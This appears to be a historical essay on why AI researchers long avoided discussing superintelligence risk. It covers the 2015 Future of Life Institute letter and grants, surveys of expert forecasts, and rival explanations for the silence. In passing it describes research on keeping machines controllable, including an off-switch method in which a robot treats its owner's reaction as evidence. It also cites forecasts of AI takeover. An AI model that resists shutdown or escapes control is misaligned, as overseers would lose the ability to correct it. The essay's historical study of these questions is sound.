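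The text of the Future of Life Institute's letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, says that AI is progressing steadily, cites the AAAI panel as a precedent and recommends research to make increasingly capable systems "robust and beneficial". It never mentions superintelligence, human-level AI or catastrophe, so a researcher who thought superintelligence was impossible could agree with every sentence. Yann LeCun of Facebook and Oren Etzioni of the Allen Institute for AI, who have both publicly played down the danger, signed it.

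Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2016) made the long-term argument in a companion document with the same title, which they wrote with advice from people at the conference. They first discussed problems such as unemployment, liability for self-driving cars and software security, then turned to machines that surpass people at most cognitive tasks. They argued that the chance of building such machines "need not be high, merely non-negligible" to justify a modest amount of research, just as a small chance of fire justifies home insurance. They also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear energy as "moonshine" less than a day before Leo Szilard thought of the chain reaction.

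This argument doesn't require a forecast, so it avoids the kind of promise that had embarrassed AI researchers in the past. The document also calls for work on problems that researchers already knew how to study. For example, it extends existing work on software verification to programs that repeatedly modify themselves, which runs into a known difficulty in mathematical logic. A sceptic who in 2009 thought the subject too vague to work on would have found these proposals more useful than another warning.

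AAAI's magazine, which had printed the "Dark Ages" discussion thirty years earlier, published the document at the end of 2015. The same issue reprinted the open letter as a letter to the editor (Russell, Dietterich and colleagues, 2015).

The organisers were careful about how they presented the subject. The Christian Science Monitor's *Elon Musk spends $10 million to stop robot uprising* quotes Tegmark as saying that his group did not call itself the "Existential Risk Institute" because it wanted "to emphasize the positive". When the institute announced its grants, he said that the *Terminator* films distracted people from the real issues. The newspaper's own headline illustrates the difficulty he faced. It was at least as lurid as the coverage of the AAAI panel in 2009, but the researchers did not retreat this time.

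These precautions are some of the better evidence that reputation still mattered in 2015. People trying to win over AI researchers thought they had to avoid sounding alarmist. But they were guarding against an association with science fiction, and they did not mention a fear of another AI winter in any of their public statements that year.

Musk announced a gift of $10 million on 15 January, after the letter appeared. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes Musk's reason: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." By Musk's account, academic endorsement led to the gift rather than the reverse. The endorsement was not entirely independent of money, because Tallinn had already paid for the conference and everyone there knew that Musk was interested. But the signatories were not responding to a grant competition, since it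 did not exist yet.

### Three hundred applications

The institute then invited proposals and received about 300 by the end of March. The Future of Life Institute's *AI grant results* (2015) notes "the short notice and unusual topic". Together, the applicants asked for about $100 million. Reviewers invited roughly the best quarter to submit full proposals, and the institute announced the 37 winners on 1 July.

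The Future of Life Institute's figures for the total awarded vary. *$11M AI safety research program launched* gives about $7 million, the *2015 Annual Report* (2016) $7.1 million, and a later page, *2015 AI Safety Grant Program*, $6.5 million. The individual awards listed in the annual report add up to $6.70 million. The report also raises the total requested to $105 million. About one applicant in eight succeeded, and on any of these figures the institute awarded roughly one dollar for every fifteen requested.

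The response shows plenty of unmet demand for funding, but less clearly a demand for funding to study superintelligence. American and European agencies had paid for work on machine ethics in the 2000s, so Tegmark exaggerated when he told Malay Mail (2015) that all earlier investment had gone into making systems more intelligent and that this was the first investment in managing them. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that added $1,186,000 to Musk's money, claimed more narrowly that these were the first grants explicitly seeking mainstream academic work on the subject. It also thought that other funders would probably have supported some of the projects, though perhaps not most of them.

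Established academics were willing to take money from a programme that the press associated with robot uprisings. Of the 37 lead investigators, 29 listed a university affiliation. At least three of these were doctoral students or had been earlier that year. At least ten were senior academics, including Russell, Selman, Bostrom, the serving presidents of AAAI and the international AI conference, a past president of AAAI, and Oxford's head of computer science.

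Most of them did not propose to study superintelligence, however. Judging by the project summaries, nine of the 37 awards were mainly about machines that match or surpass people in general ability:

| Lead investigator | Affiliation | Subject | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | University of Oxford | Policy centre for the long-term effects of AI | $1,500,000 |
| Benja Fallenstein | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Mathematical models of controllable superintelligence | $250,000 |
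| Bas Steunebrink | IDSIA | Keeping self-improving machines benevolent as they learn | $196,650 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt | Centre for Effective Altruism | Which safety work to do first | $119,670 |
| Seth Baum | Social & Environmental Entrepreneurs | Risk analysis of routes to superintelligence | $100,000 |
| Seth Herd | University of Colorado | Whether brain-like motives stay stable as a machine learns | $98,400 |
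| Katja Grace | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | Forecasting human-level AI and its effects | $49,310 |
| Ramana Kumar | University of Cambridge | How a self-modifying machine could trust its successors | $36,750 |
| Bart Selman | Cornell University | Whether the theory of computation limits superhuman AI | $24,950 |

Another four, including Russell's project on teaching machines what people value, discussed superintelligence as part of a broader subject. Grace's project could arguably be left out of the table, and Paul Christiano's, on how people could oversee machines working on problems too complex for humans, could arguably be added. The nine awards make up 35% of the total money. Most of that went to Bostrom's centre, and the other eight awards make up 13% of the total.

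Four of the nine went to people at non-profits outside the universities, and Steunebrink worked at the institute where Legg had written his thesis. Bostrom had been writing about the subject for years. Among the senior AI researchers who won grants, only Selman led a project mainly about superintelligence, and his award was the second smallest. The others proposed work on nearer problems. Dietterich wanted AI systems to detect situations their designers did not foresee, Manuela Veloso wanted robots to explain their decisions, and Michael Wellman, at the University of Michigan, planned to study how automated traders could destabilise financial markets.

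If many senior AI researchers had been hiding a concern about superintelligence, this competition gave them an excellent opportunity to reveal it. Their colleagues had endorsed the programme, and its research priorities explicitly included machines that outperform people. Yet most of the senior winners chose projects that a sincere sceptic could have proposed. Dietterich, for example, said in 2009 that the singularity was perhaps not the biggest of researchers' worries, and in 2015 he accepted a safety grant to work on a problem that matters whether or not anyone builds a superintelligence.

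This evidence excludes the more than 250 applications that failed, which Open Philanthropy says it cannot share. Senior academics might have proposed bolder projects and been rejected, or chosen more cautious topics because they expected the reviewers to prefer them. But Open Philanthropy, which attended the review panel's final meeting, thought the panel had judged proposals on quality without unduly favouring either mainstream academics or established safety researchers.

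Some applicants to the competition also withdrew their proposals, a kind of evidence missing from the funders' records of the 2000s. Open Philanthropy reports that strong proposals from leading institutions were withdrawn between the two rounds. It did not get to ask why, but it suspected that the grants were too small. The institute had told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and several applicants complained that such small sums hardly justified the work of applying. Open Philanthropy thought this might also explain why so few of the winners worked on deep learning. Embarrassment about the subject probably does not explain the withdrawals, because the applicants had already put their names to a proposal.

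### Why Selman thought opinion had changed

Selman gave his own explanation at the conference in Puerto Rico on 4 January, before the letter and eleven days before Musk's gift. He said the sentiment of "a good fraction of AI researchers" had changed in the five years since the AAAI panel because of a series of events, mainly that machine perception was "starting to work (finally!)" after more than fifty years.

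Selman explains in his slides that perception mattered so much because AI researchers had developed methods for reasoning, planning and making decisions that relied on something else to identify the machine's surroundings. Nothing could do this well. For example, he describes Stanley, a self-driving car from 2005, as driving around "blind". Once machines could see and hear, researchers could apply decades of existing methods to the real world. This made many of those methods more valuable, and Selman expected further combinations of methods to be a "game changer".

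He also pointed out that the success of deep learning had surprised the field. Its central ideas dated from the mid-1980s and mainly needed far more computing power and data, but many researchers had given up on neural networks in the meantime. Experts who had just seen an abandoned method succeed had good reason to be less confident about which other methods would fail. Selman took the success as support for Moravec's view that progress in AI depends largely on hardware.

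Selman helped write the sceptical report of 2009, then became more concerned after seeing technical results that he had not anticipated. This is what we would expect if the earlier disbelief had been sincere. He described his change of view before anyone had offered grant money, so the money cannot have caused it. Prominent backing is harder to rule out, because Bostrom's book and the warnings from Russell and Hawking had appeared the year before. Selman also listed the commercial interest of Google, Facebook and Baidu, "at a scale never seen before in our field", among the causes of faster progress. That investment would have raised the standing of anyone who made large claims about AI, so it could have reduced the fear of ridicule while also changing beliefs.

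His account has weaknesses. It gives his impression of his colleagues rather than survey results, and new evidence is the most respectable reason a scientist can give for changing their mind. In the summary of his grant project he also claimed a "general consensus" in the field that human-level AI would arrive within one or two decades, though the technical abstract limits this claim to a range of cognitive tasks. It is much more plausible that estimates of the chance of success "vary widely between researchers", as Russell and his co-authors wrote.

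The surveys only partly support Selman. If Grace is right that researchers' forecasts had changed little since the early 1970s, a shift in the typical forecast cannot explain why the subject reopened when it did. But researchers can become more worried without changing their median date, for example because they now think an early surprise is more likely, or because they can finally see what kind of system might be dangerous.

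The cases of Hinton and Bengio help test how much prominent backing mattered. Both signed the open letter in 2015, but by Legg's account they did not accept his forecast until 2023. Presumably they had not been hiding a belief in early human-level AI, since eight years of respectable discussion had not brought one out. Their cases are weaker evidence about junior researchers, because both men were eminent enough to have spoken earlier if they had wanted to.

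The events of 2012 to 2015 suggest that changed beliefs did more than the new money to reopen the subject among senior AI researchers. Prominent backing probably determined how quickly and publicly they spoke. It also gave academics who had never thought much about superintelligence a reason to connect their existing work to a new cause. The money most clearly affected people who were already committed, such as Bostrom and the researchers at the non-profits, who had already been discussing the subject openly.

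Russell explained the remaining resistance differently. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he blamed "tribalism", meaning an instinct to defend AI against what looked like attacks on it. He did not mention the fear of another winter. He could easily have done so, as he had worked in the field since the 1980s and was looking for motives other than honest disagreement.

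### Remembering winters while warning of catastrophe

Russell still had the AI winters in mind in 2025. After many people found OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointing, he told the *Financial Times* that the AI boom could turn out to be a bubble. The Decoder quotes his prediction that if progress slowed, investors would "run for the exits" and things could collapse very fast. He compared this to the 1980s, when he remembered AI systems not making money and researchers not finding enough valuable uses for them.

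Russell founded a centre at Berkeley in 2016 to study how to keep AI beneficial. In 2023 he signed a letter calling for a pause in giant AI experiments, and he told Time it was now much more likely that general-purpose AI would arrive before anyone knew how to make it safe. He campaigns publicly about superintelligence risk even though he remembers the bust of the 1980s well and thinks something like it may happen again. Russell is unusually secure and outspoken, but his case shows that the memory of a winter is not enough by itself to silence someone.

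His recollection may help explain why. Someone who remembers the bust as a commercial failure will be wary of inflated sales forecasts but has no particular reason to avoid discussing what a much more capable machine might do.

The Decoder suggests that the 2023 letter may have added to the hype, because it implied that AI systems were close to an uncontrollable breakthrough and so encouraged investors to expect enormous returns. If so, the usual objection that risk warnings sound like the old promises is still partly correct. But while a claim that machines might soon become dangerously capable reminded funders of past failures in the 2000s, in the 2020s it could make an AI company look like a good investment. A researcher thinking several years ahead might still worry that such claims will make the next bust worse.

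Other conditions have changed since the 2000s. Since 2015 a researcher has been able to apply to private funders who want this work, cite the standard AI textbook's author, and test ideas about control on machines that can already see, speak and write programs. Fear of ridicule deters researchers less when respected colleagues share the concern, and it is harder to believe that nobody can study the problem yet.

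The subject has also spread well beyond universities. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Their risk differed from that of academics in the 2000s, because their income depends on an employer and the industry's continued growth rather than on a grant panel's opinion. Each was also less exposed, as one of many signatories, than Legg was when he published his thesis in 2008. The letter is good evidence that people working in AI now discuss the pace of development openly, but not of what would have happened to an untenured professor who raised superintelligence risk twenty years earlier.

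No one has yet seen whether open discussion of superintelligence risk would survive a collapse in AI funding. Investment has grown enormously since 2015, so researchers have not had to choose between warning about powerful machines and persuading disappointed funders to keep supporting the field.

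## Other explanations for the silence

Researchers could have ignored superintelligence risk for decades without fearing another AI winter. They may have thought human-level AI was too far away to worry about, or seen nothing useful that anyone could do yet. They may have wanted to keep away from futurists and science fiction. Or their careers may have rewarded quick results, as academic careers in most fields do. More than one of these explanations can be true, and some overlap with fear for reputation.

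I. J. Good noticed the silence in 1965, before the first AI winter. Writing about the intelligence explosion, he called it "curious that this point is made so seldom outside of science fiction". The winters therefore cannot explain how the silence began, although they may help explain why it lasted.

### Too far away

Someone who expects human-level AI in a hundred years has a good reason not to work on its dangers, because they would have to guess how the machine will work, and later researchers will know much more. Russell thought this was the most likely reason his colleagues showed little interest. In *Stuart Russell on the Future of A.I*, an interview with Quanta Magazine, he recalled that people in AI in the mid-1990s "weren't really thinking about" what would happen if they succeeded, and added, "Probably it was just too far away." He had worked in the field during the bust and was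 campaigning about the risk when he said this, so he had little motive to excuse his colleagues, but he was still guessing about their reasons.

Polls give some idea of what researchers believed. In July 2006 Dartmouth College held a conference to mark fifty years since the meeting that launched AI, and the organisers polled participants. They did not publish the results, but Müller and Bostrom (2016) obtained some of them and printed them in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. One question asked for the earliest date at which machines would be able to simulate learning and every other aspect of human intelligence. Of 123 votes, 50 were for more than 50 years, 50 were for never, and only nine were for 25 years or less.

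This seems to show that four in five participants thought human-level AI was at least half a century away. However, AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey* cites Muehlhauser's warnings that many of the voters were probably college students and that some may have thought "every aspect" of intelligence included consciousness. Answers to another question from the same day suggest that the wording mattered. When the organisers asked how soon people would understand the brain's basic operations well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought, 44 of 89 voters said that people would within 50 years or already did. Only 21% said never, compared with 41% on the first question.

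The surviving participants from 1956 gave differing forecasts at the conference. McCarthy thought human-level AI was likely by 2056 but not assured. Oliver Selfridge thought computers would not reach it by then. Ray Solomonoff said really smart machines were not that far off and that the danger was political, because the technology gives individuals and governments power that can be misused. Trenchard More hoped that machines would always remain under human control. DARPA had helped pay for the conference and sponsored several dozen graduate students and postdoctoral researchers to attend, so these men discussed the long term in front of both a funder and the next generation of researchers.

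Alexander Kruel, who wrote for the community blog LessWrong, began emailing questions about AI risk to academics and other experts in 2011. According to AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews*, he interviewed 37 people, and 20 of them gave complete numerical answers about timing. Their median estimates for AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming were a 10% chance by 2025, 50% by 2035 and 90% by 2070. These dates are early, possibly because ten of the 27 interviewees with usable forecasts were AGI researchers, by AI Impacts' count.

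Yet most of the interviewees found it implausible that human-level AI would cause human extinction. Pat Hayes, who had argued against human-level AI as a goal, said the probability was "Zero. The whole idea is ludicrous." Paul Cohen said it was near zero, and Peter Gacs near 1%. But Michael Dyer, a professor, was certain that people would lose their dominance, and thought they would survive only "if our robot masters decide to keep some of us around". He let Kruel publish this under his name.

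The answers, including Hayes's, may partly be reactions to Kruel's email. The email, which *Interview series on risks from AI* reproduces, told recipients that he was neither a journalist nor affiliated with a university. Some readers of the blog complained that his questions looked crankish and would put researchers off examining the subject seriously.

Müller and Bostrom ran a more systematic survey of four groups in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person, how soon superintelligence might follow, and whether the long-term effect on humanity would be good or bad.

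| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Median chance of superintelligence within 30 years afterwards | Mean chance of an "extremely bad" outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants in a 2011 conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2048 | 60% | 18% |
| Participants in two AGI conferences in 2012 | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2040 | 90% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2050 | 55% | 6% |
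| 100 most-cited living AI authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2050 | 50% | 8% |
| All | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2040 | 75% | 18% |

The most-cited authors are the best sample of eminent mainstream researchers. Their median date was only ten years later than that of the AGI enthusiasts, and they also gave a 10% chance of such machines by 2024. The two groups differed much more over what would happen next. The most-cited authors gave superintelligence a 50% chance of following within 30 years, whereas the AGI group gave it 90%. So by 2013, a belief that such machines were far off does not by itself explain why the mainstream was less worried. Many mainstream researchers seem to have expected capable machines within a few decades but doubted that these would quickly lead to something much more powerful.

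Some people may not have replied to Müller and Bostrom's survey because they thought the subject was nonsense. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had criticised AI since the 1960s, refused to fill in what he called a "biased questionnaire" and said that any discussion of imminent superintelligence showed "no understanding of the failure of all work in AI". On a list of non-respondents, he would look just like a researcher who was afraid to answer. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 randomly chosen non-respondents to reply, but only three did. The two most-cited authors among them expected advanced AI earlier than their group's average. That is mildly reassuring, but the sample is far too small to settle the matter.

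The figure of 8% for an extremely bad outcome, which the questionnaire defined as an existential catastrophe, is also ambiguous. It is much higher than the answers most of Kruel's interviewees gave, and Müller and Bostrom promised anonymity while Kruel published names. We would expect such a difference if researchers hid their fears in public. But the people and the questions also differed, and a few high answers can raise the average of a group of 29 considerably. If three people had answered 70% and the other 26 a little under 1%, the average would still be 8%.

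All of these polls except the 2006 one were taken after the 2000s. They show that disbelief in the danger was common among researchers who had nothing obvious to gain by pretending, but opinions may have been different in 2003.

### Nothing useful to do yet

A researcher could believe that superintelligence was dangerous and still reasonably work on something else. Engineers usually make a machine safe by studying its design, and nobody had a design for human-level AI in the 2000s. Someone who guessed wrongly about the design might have wasted a career. Yudkowsky recorded this objection from people who agreed that Friendly AI, his name for advanced AI that is safe and beneficial, was an important problem but thought nobody yet understood enough to tackle it. In 2021, *AI Risk Skepticism* still listed "AI Safety Can't be Done Today" as a common objection.

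Alon Halevy, a computer scientist at the University of Washington and an editor at the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, was unconcerned for almost the opposite reason. He said that building a system anyone could call reasonably intelligent was so hard that making it friendly "will be an issue that is relatively easy to solve". If he was right, early work on the problem would be a waste of time because later researchers would solve it easily enough. This looks like sincere disbelief, since he discussed the subject under his own name and mentioned neither funding nor reputation.

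Both opinions are hard to justify without having worked on the problem. Halevy's remark doesn't explain why control should be easier than intelligence, and Omohundro had argued that almost any goal would give an advanced system dangerous drives. The people who thought the problem was impossible to study had mostly not tried to study it.

Later work suggests that they could have started earlier. Russell's group at Berkeley developed a method in which a machine treats a person's commands as evidence about what they want, rather than as goals to achieve at any cost. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* of Russell's *Human Compatible* illustrates the idea with a robot told to make paperclips. If the robot starts turning its owner's dog into paperclips and the owner lunges for the off switch, the robot takes this as a sign that it has misunderstood, which gives it a reason to let the owner switch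 it off. The method has serious gaps, because a robot cannot learn the right explanation of a person's behaviour if it never considers it, but will learn almost nothing if it considers every possible explanation.

This method uses Bayesian reasoning, in which the machine updates probabilities as evidence comes in. AI researchers already used such reasoning widely in the 2000s, and no obvious technical obstacle prevented someone from starting work on the method then. This suggests that the problem was not impossible to study, though researchers may still have believed it was.

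### Futurists and science fiction

Academics judge an idea partly by who promotes it. In the 2000s the people warning about superintelligence were mostly outsiders, and some held other unusual views. Of the 65 published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined, 18 came from what he calls a "relatively tight-knit group of futurists" who emerged in the 1990s. They discussed the singularity and transhumanism, the idea that people should use technology to exceed their biological limits, on mailing lists. Most people knew the subject only from films, and an AI professor who raised the danger would have sounded like one of these futurists.

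There is some direct evidence of this discomfort. In an interview (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn recalled a conference talk in Oxford by Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer. Looks told his fellow developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". *AI Risk Skepticism* quotes AAAI's description of its 2009 panel, which says the experts were sceptical of "the radical views expressed by futurists and science-fiction authors".

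*AI Risk Skepticism* also collects several dozen insults critics have used against people who worry about AI, such as "crypto-religious", "nerd Apocalypse" and "Frankenstein complex". The list comes from an advocate arguing against those critics, and many of the insults are from the 2010s. Still, most compare the worry to religion, fantasy or a fear of technology. The list includes "hype", but nothing on it refers to lost funding or a previous bust.

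Researchers who avoided futurists were also protecting their reputations, so this too was a deterrent. But fear of looking like a futurist predicts different behavior from fear of looking like the researchers who overpromised before the winters. People who were ashamed of past promises should have avoided all grand claims about AI, yet the AAAI panel promised great advances in medicine and transportation. People who were embarrassed by futurists should have become more willing to talk once eminent scientists took up the subject, even if they still remembered the winters. This is roughly what happened in 2014 and 2015. The change in who was speaking explains the new openness better than a fading memory of the winters does, although technical results also improved at about the same time.

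The two fears could also have worked together. Yudkowsky wrote that, because of how such talk had gone for the field before, it was already "daring enough" to discuss human-level AI openly. He thought that someone who had dared that much would find it ridiculous to go on to discuss machines far beyond human ability, and even more ridiculous to plan for making them safe. However, Yudkowsky was watching the field from outside, and he was one of the futurists that academics were avoiding.

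### Quick results

Ordinary academic pressures could have kept AI researchers away from superintelligence risk even if the field had never overpromised. Junior academics need publications within a few years, referees prefer claims they can check, and funders want to see progress before a grant ends. Research on machines that do not exist yet does badly by all of these standards. The same pressures apply in fields such as chemistry and economics, and they might also explain why so few people in neighbouring subjects studied the risk.

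At the 2006 Dartmouth conference, Minsky blamed a similar problem on fashion and ambition rather than on funders' fears. He complained that too many people in AI did what was popular and published only their successes. He thought progress needed a few bright researchers who followed their own ideas instead of repeating their advisers' work, but that too many students were going into business or law.

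The rewards for long-range thinking may also have shrunk outside AI. Muehlhauser suggests that futurism arguably peaked in the 1950s and 1960s, when governments put large sums into institutes such as RAND, which developed a formal method for pooling experts' forecasts. Simon and Good made their predictions when people took such predictions seriously. If forecasting then went out of fashion in every field, AI forecasts would have become rarer after 1970 even without an AI winter.

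But this explanation accounts for indifference better than it accounts for ridicule. Academics in a department that rewards quick results have little reason to read about superintelligence, but no particular reason to call colleagues cranks for doing so. The explanation also applies poorly to tenured professors, who were free to spend a summer on an essay about the subject and almost never did.

### Survivors and newcomers

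If personal memory of a winter deterred people, those who had lived through one should have been quieter than those who arrived later. McDermott said in 1984 that the uneasy researchers were those with more than about four years in the field. But some of the best-known examples contradict this prediction.

Hans Moravec and David Waltz both published forecasts without waiting for the field's reputation to recover. Moravec published forecasts of human-level AI when hardly anyone else did, and he once said there was "certainly a finite chance" that the process would go wrong "and the robots will eat us". Waltz published his forecast while DARPA was cutting its AI budget.

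Russell and Norvig raised the subject in their mainstream AI textbook, whose first edition, published in 1995, ends with a section on what happens if the field succeeds. In the opening of *Human Compatible*, which the bookseller AbeBooks reproduces in part, Russell recalls reading *Small World*, a novel about literary scholars, a few years before he and Norvig began writing the textbook. The novel's hero asks a panel of leading theorists what would follow if everyone agreed with them, which causes consternation because they had cared more about winning the argument. Russell realised that he could put a similar question to the leaders of AI, who had always wanted to build human-level machines but had given little or no thought to what would happen if they did.

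In *Defining Intelligence*, Russell describes the outlook in 1994 as "a fairly balanced picture", with potentially enormous benefits for humanity. His textbook, which raised the question of what would happen if AI succeeded, came out while the field was still recovering from an AI winter. It became the standard text, so anyone who taught from it had a respectable reason to spend a class on the question. However, Russell himself did not begin speaking out about the danger until around 2013. He had been free to ask the question in 1995, but apparently he didn't find it urgent for nearly two decades.

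Andrew Ng started his research career after the bust and was one of the most successful members of his generation. In 2015 he compared worrying about superintelligence to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. His point was that superintelligence was far off. Russell responded to this point in a passage that *Book Review* quotes, where he imagines astronomers finding an asteroid that will hit the Earth in 2069. Nobody would wait until 2068 to start work, because the right time to start depends on how long the preparations take as well as on the date of the impact.

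A handful of famous people cannot show which generation was quieter on average. Müller and Bostrom's survey is a little more useful. They describe the most-cited authors in it as "senior and older than the average academic" and mostly technical, with many from the United States, so this group must have included many people who had worked through the late 1980s. Their answers were almost the same as those of the Greek researchers, who gave the same median date and a slightly lower chance of catastrophe. If living through the American bust strongly affected what people would say about the future, we might expect a larger difference. But Müller and Bostrom do not give ages for the Greek group, and only one in ten of its members replied.

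A defender of the deterrence claim can reply that a winter can influence people who did not live through it. Teachers warn their students, referees enforce standards they learned from their own referees, and a norm can last long after people have forgotten the reason for it. Legg, for example, was a schoolboy during the bust and learned about the winters from books. Ng might have picked up his indifference from older colleagues without knowing why they were indifferent.

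This is plausible, but it makes the claim much harder to test, because a survivor who speaks out can be counted as an exception and a newcomer who dismisses the danger can be said to have inherited the fear. Historians could check whether students whose advisers lost grants in the 1980s were later more reluctant to discuss superintelligence than other students. They could also compare countries, since Haigh found that AI funding and publications in South Korea kept rising when the American field was shrinking. If Korean researchers were equally silent about superintelligence risk, the memory of a local winter probably wasn't what kept Americans quiet. None of the histories of AI cited so far makes either comparison.

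In 2026, a machine-learning researcher who had joined the field during the deep-learning boom described about twelve years of arguing about AI risk. At first, colleagues openly mocked the idea, and people in deep learning dismissed Russell as a representative of "good old fashioned AI", the methods that machine learning had replaced. By 2016, after a widely read paper on concrete safety problems and the first safety workshop at a leading machine-learning conference, the mockery had mostly given way to polite indifference. Strangers at conferences would say that work on preventing an AI takeover sounded "cool", but that they mostly just thought about their own research area.

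The researcher found this baffling and felt that people were changing the subject as they might with a cult member. Those who objected mostly thought that real AI was too far off, or that talk of extinction distracted from more pressing problems. The researcher also suspected that the leaders of deep learning did not want to hear about dangers just as their long-neglected methods were starting to work. The account does not mention AI winters. The researcher is a committed advocate who remembers being right when others were not, and so may make colleagues' reasons sound weaker than they were. But an advocate looking for discreditable motives could easily have mentioned fear of another winter.

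Some researchers did fear for funding. *AI Risk Skepticism* reports that senior researchers contacted the people who wrote a paper on deliberately malevolent AI because they were concerned about the paper's effect on the future development and funding of AI research. This is pressure to keep quiet for the sake of funding, but the senior researchers were worried that AI would look too dangerous. That worry is closer to Horvitz's fear of a public backlash than to the memory of a field that had delivered too little.

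### How winters could produce disbelief

The AI winters may have contributed to the silence without making researchers afraid. *Artificial intelligence. Fears of an AI pioneer* (2015), an interview with Russell in *Science*, begins by stating that sluggish progress, "especially during the 'AI winter' of the 1970s and 1980s", made worries about dangerous machines seem far-fetched. On this view, researchers stayed away from the subject because they had watched the technology stall and sincerely concluded that the danger was remote.

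Researchers may have learned from the failed programs themselves how hard human-level AI would be. Funding cuts may then have slowed the work further, making the next decade's results look even less impressive. The most ambitious students may also have left when grants became scarce, leaving behind people who had never expected much. By 2000 a researcher could have sincerely concluded from the state of the field that superintelligence was centuries away, even though that state was partly the result of earlier cuts.

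How much this matters depends on whether more money would have produced faster progress. Muehlhauser cites the standard textbook's account that funding for neural networks almost disappeared after a critical book in 1969. Since that approach eventually led to the breakthroughs of the 2010s, the cuts might have delayed the evidence that changed people's minds. But if Selman was right that deep learning mainly needed faster computers and more data, extra AI grants would not have brought the results forward by much, because faster computers came largely from an industry that did not depend on AI.

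Even a large indirect effect of this kind would not support the usual deterrence claim, because these researchers would have stayed away out of sincere disbelief. The winters would still be a cause of the neglect, but changing the researchers' behaviour would have required new evidence rather than braver colleagues or safer jobs.

### Comparing the explanations across the cases

The table compares the five explanations across the seven cases. "Favours" means the evidence in that case supports the explanation more than it supports the others. "Fits" means the evidence is compatible with the explanation but does not single it out. "Missing" means there is little or no evidence either way.

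| Case | Fear after the winters | Danger too distant or unlikely | Nothing useful to do yet | Dislike of futurists and science fiction | Pressure for quick results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of the 1960s and British cuts of 1973 | Fits | Favours | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| 1984 panel and the bust | Fits | Fits | Missing | Missing | Fits |
| Senior researchers on respectability | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
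| First AGI conferences and Legg's thesis | Fits | Fits | Missing | Fits | Fits |
| AAAI panel of 2008–09 | Fits | Favours | Fits | Fits | Missing |
| Research funders in the 2000s | Missing | Missing | Missing | Missing | Fits |
| Safety grants of 2015 | Missing | Favours | Fits | Fits | Fits |

In the first row, the main evidence for distance is the 1972 survey, in which about three-quarters of respondents expected human-level machines to take more than 20 years. For the AAAI panel, the evidence is the technical reasons members gave for their scepticism, though McAllester dissented. For 2015, it is Selman's account of why opinion changed. The row for funders is nearly empty because agencies published what they funded, which doesn't show what researchers were afraid to propose.

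The respectability row is the hardest to mark. Nilsson's testimony would support fear as the explanation if the silence were only about building human-level machines, but he didn't say that his colleagues were avoiding the subject of those machines' dangers.
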